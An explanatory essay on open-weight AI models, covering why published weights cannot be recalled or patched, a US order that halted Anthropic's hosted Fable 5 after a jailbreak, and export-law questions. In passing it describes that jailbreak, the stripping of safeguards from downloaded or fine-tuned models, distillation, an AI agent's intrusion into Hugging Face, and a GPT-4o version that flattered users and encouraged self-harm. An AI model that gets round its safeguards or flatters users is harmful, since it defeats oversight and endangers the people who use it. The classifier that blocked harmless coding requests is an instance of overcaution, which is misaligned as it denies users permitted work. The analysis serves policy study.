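# Open-weight AI models and the loss of the power to withdraw them

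## What model weights are and what control over them allows

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all published models this way. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's are instead hosted models, whose weights stay on servers that the developer controls or authorises. Users of hosted models only send requests and get answers back.

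If something goes wrong with a hosted model, the company that hosts it can change it or switch it off for everybody at once. Once a model's weights are published, copies sit on other people's machines, and no company or government can reach all of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a company that itself publishes weights.

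Open-weight models are also no longer far behind the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The developer sets the weights during training by running the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the output a little closer to the desired one. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open-weight models that weights encode what a model has learned, though its architecture and training data matter too. Once training stops, the weights are a fixed set of numbers in ordinary computer files. Copying them costs almost nothing, and a copy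 works exactly as well as the original.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to its page on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models (*GLM-5.3*). At two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Storing the numbers less precisely, called quantisation, makes the files much smaller, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gave 217 gigabytes as the minimum. Running a model of this size is harder than storing it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a little over half as many weights, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. People who can't afford this can rent the machines from a cloud company.

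Journalists and developers often call open-weight models "open source". The term is usually wrong, because the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data and code.

### Between hosting and publication

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options for releasing a model on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, then through an API (a channel by which other software sends it requests), and then through an API that also lets customers train their own version, which stays on the developer's servers. The next step, letting people download the weights, reduces the developer's control the most. Publishing the data and code as well, as a few developers do, helps others study and rebuild the model but reduces the developer's control only a little further.

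Some developers use a staged release, in which they widen access step by step before making the weights downloadable and look for problems at each step. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Z.ai had acknowledged beforehand that once the weights were released, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

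Two weeks is short when serious study of a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to research quoted by NTIA. The vetting was also temporary. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models. A staged release allows time to find faults while the developer can still fix them, but that time ends if the last stage is publishing the weights.

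A developer can give vetted researchers access to a model in two ways. It can let them probe the model on its own servers, where it can end their access at any time. Or it can send them the weights and rely on their promises and their computer security. If one of them passes the files on, the effect is the same as publication. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, within days of the company offering it to approved researchers.

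*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses three technical options between closed and open release: splitting a model so that part of it runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, making a model run only on particular secure hardware, and distributing an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has prepared. None of these counts as an open-weight release, because the user cannot run the whole model independently. None is ready for large models. Split models are slow because the two parts have to keep exchanging messages, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part. Encrypted models are practical only up to tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

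### What a host can do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do if a hosted model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block particular users or groups, limit how many requests they make, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down or even destroy it. Developers can also combine these measures. Filtering suits a model that gives out designs for pathogens, while a cap on requests slows down someone mass-producing misinformation. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable there.

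All of this requires the host to see what people do with the model. It also helps to have an earlier version to restore. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot roll it back.

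The table shows what happens to each of six powers. A "holder" here means any person or organisation with a copy of the weights.

| Power | Host, before publication | Developer, after publication | Any holder, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Yes, across the whole service | Only on its own service | Only on its own copy |
| Refuse a user | Yes | Only on its own service; the user can download a copy instead | Only on its own copy |
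| Change the safeguards | Yes, for all users at once | Can offer a new version, which holders may ignore | Yes, on its own copy, and can remove them |
| Retrain the model | Yes, for all users at once | Can train a successor; existing copies stay as they are | Can train its own copy further |
| Restore an earlier version | Yes, for all users at once | Only on its own service | Yes, if it kept the files |
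| Shut the model down | Yes, for everyone | Can close its own service; the copies keep running | Can delete its own copy |

The column for hosts somewhat overstates their control. A host sees requests and answers, but often has little idea what a customer's product does with them. Users trick hosted models into ignoring their safeguards, and researchers have trained the safeguards out of a hosted model through the developer's own fine-tuning API, though in that case the host can detect the attempt and cut off the account. Where a developer lets partner companies hold the weights, its powers depend on their cooperation. O'Brien and colleagues also expect companies to hesitate to use their power to withdraw a model that customers have come to rely on, particularly if a competitor would take those customers.

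Everything in that column also depends on nobody stealing the weights, because the developer would have no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

### One copy and every copy

Publishing a model's weights both "gives up control" and "gives users control", in different senses of the word.

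Each holder of a model's weights controls its own copy. A model on the holder's own hardware stays the same until the holder changes it, whereas a company using a model through an API may find that the version behind it has changed. Solaiman and colleagues count this stability among the benefits of running a model locally, along with privacy and unrestricted freedom to adapt the model. A hospital, for example, can use the model while keeping patient records on its own machines. A holder can also decline an update it dislikes, and nobody can withdraw its access to the model.

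*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) states that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses each of its means of control "with respect to that copy". The developer may still run its own service with the same model, where it can monitor use, refuse requests and correct the model as before. The loss is therefore easy to miss on the day of publication, when the developer's website works just as it did the day before. But no one can now withdraw the model, which means ending all use of it by everyone, or patch it, which means correcting a fault for all its users. These two abilities, together with retraining the model for all users at once, make up the power to correct a model.

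*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. Three of them benefit the people who hold copies, who get wider access, easier customisation and the ability to adapt and run a model locally. The other two are losses for the developer, who cannot rescind access to those copies and cannot monitor or moderate their use. The holders do not gain the powers the developer loses. Each has complete control over their own copy, but withdrawing the model would require all of them to agree, because one refusal is enough to keep it in use.

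Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can train it further, but cannot rebuild the model with different data or a different design unless the developer has also published the training data and methods. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper that argues for fully open models, warns that an organisation relying on somebody else's weights may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing or changes its terms. What holders can do also depends on their skill and money. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run what they download, from developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. These differences shrink when someone shares a derivative model (one made by altering published weights), because ordinary users can download it without knowing how to make it. By early September 2026, the GLM-5.3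 page already listed 3 further-trained versions and 37 quantised ones. It also showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, though the number of people and organisations holding copies is unknown.

Many people use an open-weight model through a company that runs a copy for them, without holding the weights themselves. That company can monitor their use, refuse them service or change the model it serves them, just as OpenAI can with GPT-4o. The one important difference is that these users can get the same model elsewhere.

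### Private and public control

When a law turns out badly, a legislature can amend or repeal it, a court may strike it down, and voters can replace the legislators. A public agency answers to courts and elected officials. These public procedures are slow and often disappointing, but people who had no part in the original decision can use them.

The owner of a hosted model is the one who corrects it. O'Brien and colleagues use an imagined incident to show how this would work even at a conscientious company. Agents running on the company's model take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and the company learns of it from journalists. The small country has no say in the response, which begins when the company's security manager calls an emergency meeting. The company reduces the number of requests that most customers can make per hour, and tells customers, other firms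 and the relevant government agencies what it has done.

Companies sometimes act on a state's order, as Anthropic did when it suspended two of its models in June 2026. Toh and Jain would go further and make public authority the rule. They want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to decide who may use models of a given capability and on what terms, which developers now mostly decide. They concede that restricting the most capable models concentrates capability in fewer hands. Their plan also keeps the weights of those models unpublished, which is necessary because a regulator can order a correction only if someone is able to carry it out.

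It is an open question whether the power to correct a model should belong to the company that built it or to a body that answers to the public. Publishing the weights ends that power rather than transferring it to the public. Individuals, foreign governments, criminals and rival firms receive copies, but the public as a body receives nothing it could use to correct the model. Tse and colleagues count the wider spread of influence over AI as a benefit of openness, and it may well be one, but that influence does not include the power to withdraw or patch the model. A legislature that wants a say in how anyone uses the model therefore has to act before publication, while the model still has a host.

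## How a hosted model was withdrawn on a government's order

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within about five hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

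### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and officials had not objected.

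On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

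Anthropic did not take the two models down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Lutnick ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models remained available.

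Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the government lifted its controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day.

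By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios noted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the concern about foreign nationals. Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, so the settlement seems to have addressed the jailbreak but not nationality.

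### How serious the jailbreak was

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese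 access with it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

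Anthropic's later tests supported its description. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

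On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what the jailbreak had exposed. The government's case is stronger when judged by what officials could rule out on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and Amazon had just bypassed some of the safeguards. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the view that the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is sensible for a hosted model, because a mistaken suspension can end as soon as the facts are clear.

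It does not explain why American citizens could keep using a supposed cyber weapon while British and Canadian users could not. Brown makes this point in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* and suspects retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then designated it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection.

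### Whether using a model is an export

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

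Neither settles whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export, since the weights never leave the servers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

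Congress had also been working on a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. The bill is good evidence of this but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

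The government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because users can distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers this argument by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. If that possibility does not make sharing the runnable version a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release of the model.

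Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers whether the model's answers could count as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. But only dangerous answers would then be exports. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Mayer Brown sees a further weakness in Lutnick's use of the military-intelligence rule to restrict foreigners from every country, since the rule names particular countries.

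The one lawsuit that raised these issues during the suspension ended before a court resolved any of them. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Who held which power

The government could order the withdrawal, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation because the models ran on machines that the company and its cloud partners controlled. Officials asked for that cooperation for hours without getting it. From Friday evening, refusing could be a crime. Legion says in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat of enforcement.

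Anthropic still determined how far the order reached in practice. It could not check users' nationality, so it shut everyone out, including Americans, who would otherwise have kept both models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. To restore access, Lutnick had to decide who could have it, and Anthropic and its cloud partners had to switch it on.

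Users had no say in the decision and got no warning, although Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. These British users could not vote out the officials who ordered its withdrawal. Several European politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on AI that a foreign government can switch off, and this view has since become an argument for open weights.

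American legislators had little more influence. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the legal basis, the evidence and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it classes something as an emerging technology. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing of new AI models. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" anyway. Opponents of public review can fairly cite this case as an example of one official deciding a great deal by letter.

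One of the four, Ted Lieu, has since proposed the AI Kill Switch Act with another member, Nathaniel Moran. According to CyberScoop, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading AI companies to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Anthropic already had those means in June because it had kept the weights.

### The same order against published weights

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June and Lutnick had sent the same letter three days later, the first difficulty would have been legal, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a plausible defence even for the hosted Fable 5, and it would apply much more clearly to files that anyone can download. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, would have controlled the weights of advanced models,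 but Reddie notes that it did not cover open-weight models because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication.

Congress could abolish the exemption. If it had, Anthropic could partly obey the letter by closing its own service and removing the files from its download page, perhaps by 10 p.m. as before. But everyone who had downloaded the weights during those three days would still have them. Anthropic would not know who all these people were and could not delete the weights from their machines.

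The company therefore cannot carry out the order, even if it is willing. Lutnick could write to the holders of the weights instead, but he would have to identify them first, and many would be outside American jurisdiction. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

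The repair would fail on published weights for the same reason. Anthropic's new classifier protects Fable 5 because every request passes through it, but a person running the weights at home could leave it out, along with the old classifiers. Publishing the weights would also have removed much of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since the two share an underlying model and anyone with the weights can train away any refusals it has learned.

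Fable 5, a hosted model, was withdrawn on a government order in June. Kimi K2.7 matched everything in Amazon's report when Anthropic tested it. It comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The members of Congress had asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. If the danger lay in what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, the order removed one source of that danger but could do nothing about Kimi K2.7.

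### What the order could not reach

Switching off a hosted model leaves its weights intact. A thief who had copied the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier could have kept using them during the 18 days when every paying customer was locked out. The attackers best able to steal weights include state intelligence services, the users Lutnick said he was worried about. A spy agency has good reason to keep stolen weights to itself, so theft is more likely to add one holder than the hundreds of thousands that can follow publication.

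Distillation limits withdrawal in a similar way. Cutting off access stops someone from collecting more of the model's answers, but it doesn't remove the answers already collected or any model trained on them.

Lawful users suffered most of the visible harm. Moussouris pointed out that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems need to ask. Those defenders lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. When it came back, the new classifier blocked more of their harmless requests than the old one had, particularly in routine coding and debugging.

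## Why published copies cannot be recalled or patched

To recall published weights, a developer would have to reach every copy, including altered copies and copies on machines it doesn't know about. Alibaba's Qwen models, the most downloaded open-weight family, are an example of how widely copies spread and how quickly a developer loses track of them.

### How copies spread

Alibaba publishes Qwen models on Hugging Face and runs a similar platform of its own, ModelScope. People download the files to laptops, company servers and rented machines in data centres. Some organisations keep a mirror, a complete copy that their staff or the public can download, so that they don't depend on the original page. Backup software copies the files again, often without anyone thinking about it.

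Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026 by its August report, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The figures for Google and Meta were 418 million and 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba put Qwen's downloads above 3 billion. Some of the difference may come from downloads that Hugging Face cannot count, such as those from ModelScope.

Neither figure is a count of holders. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's stored files as a download, which is why Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the measure very noisy. A server that fetches the model every time it restarts adds a download with each restart, but someone who downloads it once and gives the disk to fifty colleagues adds only one. The number of Qwen holders is probably far below two billion, but nobody has a list of them.

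People also publish altered versions of the models they download. In August Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivative models based on Qwen, and Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 more appeared every day. By the end of November there were over 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

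Many of these derivatives are compressed versions for ordinary computers. A popular format for them is GGUF, which the free program llama.cpp can run. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54. Other people made the remaining 99.8%. Unsloth, a group that specialises in such conversions, made one of them, and its download page, *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, gives a one-line command that downloads the model and starts it on the user's machine. Someone who uses this command never has to visit Alibaba's page, and Alibaba has no particular way of finding out who they are.

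Companies in other countries can build further products on derivatives. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese article on the August report. Some had been trained further, and others had been compressed or converted for particular hardware. A Chinese developer that wanted to recall its model would therefore have to deal with the American companies that had built on it, and then with everyone who had downloaded from them.

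Once the files are on a disk, the model will still work if the holder disconnects the machine from the internet. Holders often want this. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent, the safeguards of leading closed models blocked its team from analysing the captured attack code. The AI Wire reports that the team instead used a compressed copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A recall that could disable a model on any machine could also have stopped this analysis.

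### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose a developer knows all 1,000 people or organisations that hold its model and asks them to delete their copies. If each complies independently with a probability of 0.99, an average of ten will keep their copies, and the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The table shows how the chance changes with the number of holders and with how reliable they are.

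| Holders | Chance that all comply, at 0.99 each | Chance that all comply, at 0.999 each | Average copies left, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 22,000 | 100 |

An even chance of getting back all 1,000 copies requires each holder to comply with a probability of about 0.9993. With 100,000 holders, the required probability is 0.999993, which allows about seven refusals in a million.

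GLM-5.3 had 410,074 downloads in a month. If one in a hundred represented a separate holder, there would be about 4,100 holders. Even if each independently had a 99.9% chance of complying with a recall, the chance that all of them would comply is about 1 in 60. This assumes that Z.ai could contact every holder, which it cannot.

Real holders differ in how willing they are to comply, which lowers the chance of a complete recall. For any given average rate of compliance, that chance is highest when all holders are equally reliable. If 999 holders are certain to delete their copies and one is certain to refuse, average compliance is 99.9% but a complete recall is impossible. The people a developer would most like to take the model away from, such as criminals who are already using it, are the least likely to cooperate.

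The assumption of independence is more questionable. If ten cloud companies stored all 1,000 copies for their customers, and each company had a 0.99 probability of deleting everything it stored, the recall would have a 90% chance of success, because only ten decisions would matter. A recall therefore looks much more feasible for a model that exists only in a few large data centres. But a model that anyone can download doesn't stay there, and the recall fails if a single customer keeps a copy on a disk at home.

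If ten out of 1,000 copies of a model's weights survive deletion, they can be used to replace the other 990. By contrast, when a carmaker recalls 1,000 cars and ten owners ignore the letter, the recall still removes 99% of the danger because the remaining cars can't be copied. If everyone who holds the weights passes them to one new person per round, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. Even a very large model of 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

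An incomplete recall can still reduce some harms. If the ten remaining holders keep their copies to themselves, far fewer people will be using the model than before. This would help against harms that depend on many casual users, such as a flood of fake images, but much less against harms that one capable group can cause alone.

### Keeping a model and running it

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one of the largest open models, with 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tunguz. It is also close to the leading closed models in some kinds of work. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the best model, according to 凤凰网. At least in software engineering, people can therefore download a model nearly as capable as Claude Fable 5, which the US government had Anthropic switch off in June.

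At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. The disk uses no electricity while it sits in a drawer, and an outsider could not tell what is on it by looking at it.

To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of it. Holding 1.4 terabytes takes 18 of these chips, and the text the model is processing needs memory as well. At Solaiman and colleagues' estimate of $200,000 for eight H100s, 18 would cost $450,000, not including the servers. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but running the model would still take a large server. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because of the computing power and expertise these models require.

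A program can get round this, though slowly, by leaving most of the weights on disk and reading them when it needs them. If it had to read all 1.4 terabytes for every word from a disk that delivers 7 gigabytes per second, each word would take more than three minutes. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each word, which cuts the wait considerably. Llama.cpp can spread the work between a computer's processor, graphics chip and disk. By August, people had published GGUF versions for llama.cpp of models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights.

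Running a smaller model takes hardly more hardware than storing it. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a 27-billion-weight model compressed to about one bit per weight. It takes up 3.9 gigabytes and produces about 44 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on a laptop. Compression this severe usually makes a model less capable, but anyone who can store this one can also run it.

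Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. The largest models are the most likely to be dangerous, but they also have the fewest copies and cost the most to run, so a government or a cloud company has some chance of noticing or preventing their use even though it cannot find the copies.

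That chance is likely to shrink over time. A disk with Kimi K3 on it will hold exactly the same model in five years, while the hardware to run it will probably be cheaper and the compression better. The holder can also rent hardware for the few hours they need it. Someone who cannot afford to run a model today therefore has a reason to keep a copy, particularly if they expect the download page to disappear.

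### What a takedown removes

A developer that regrets a release can delete the model's download page, as can the platform hosting it. Copies already downloaded stay in use, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending service to a model can make it much less accessible.

Removing a model from a hosting platform can considerably reduce access for people who have no copy of their own. A beginner who types Unsloth's one-line command would get an error message. A company whose servers fetch the model from Hugging Face at every restart might find its product broken after the next one. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the model pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Because downloads are so concentrated, a platform could deter most casual users by removing a fairly small number of popular pages.

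Derivatives are harder for a platform to remove than exact copies. Other people have made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards, which Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel cite in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* as an example of how quickly copies spread. If OpenAI deleted the page for gpt-oss-120b, that alone would not remove them. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model theirs is based on, so a platform could search for derivatives labeled this way. To find the others, investigators would have to compare weights. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for inferring a derivative's base model and for hiding a watermark in the weights that survives some changes. Both make anonymous copying harder, but a determined person can defeat them.

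New copies can appear faster than a platform's staff can review them. Putting a model back online takes one command and a new account, and people increasingly leave this to software. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, counting datasets and apps as well as models, came from programs that identified themselves as AI agents. People can also share files directly, without a platform. Meta's first LLaMA model spread through a leak, so there was no public download page to take down.

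### Why a patch reaches only some copies

To issue a patch, the developer trains a corrected version of the model and publishes it beside the old one, without having to find the holders or make them delete anything. Each holder then has to hear about the new version, download it, check that their product still works with it and switch over. Tse and colleagues note that developers who use an open-weight model are not guaranteed to adopt a fix.

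A correction is most likely to reach a product whose software checks Hugging Face for the latest version of the model whenever it starts. If the model's developer replaces the files on the same page, the product gets the correction automatically. But careful engineers often prevent this by tying their product to one particular version, because an unannounced change could break it.

Whether holders update depends largely on whom the fault hurts. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses has a strong reason to replace it, and the main obstacles are that it may not hear about the fault or be able to pay for the tests. If the fault is that the model helps people design pathogens, most holders lose nothing by keeping the old version, and the few who want that help will make sure to keep it. Publishing a patch may also alert them to what the old version can do. Patching published weights is therefore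 a reasonable remedy for many accidents but a poor one for deliberate misuse.

Derivatives keep the fault even when the original developer has corrected it. A compressed version is fairly simple to fix, since someone can run the conversion again on the new weights. But people outside Alibaba made nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen, and Alibaba cannot make them redo them. A model that someone has trained further is harder to correct, because its maker has to repeat the training on the corrected original, which requires the same data, more computing time and continued interest in the project. The maker might instead be able to add the difference between the old and new weights directly to the derivative, as both are lists of numbers of the same length, but would have to test whether the result still worked and whether the fault was gone.

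The repeated training can also undo the repair. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. A derivative built on the corrected weights may therefore behave much like one built on the faulty weights.

A correction can be lost at each step between the developer and the user. It may have to pass through someone who trains a specialised version and someone else who compresses that version before it reaches the user. If each of these three adopts it with a probability of 0.8, the user ends up with it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the probability could fall to zero at any stage where a derivative is neglected. When many products share one base model, they can also all fail in the same way at the same time, which Tse and colleagues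 list among the main accident risks of open weights.

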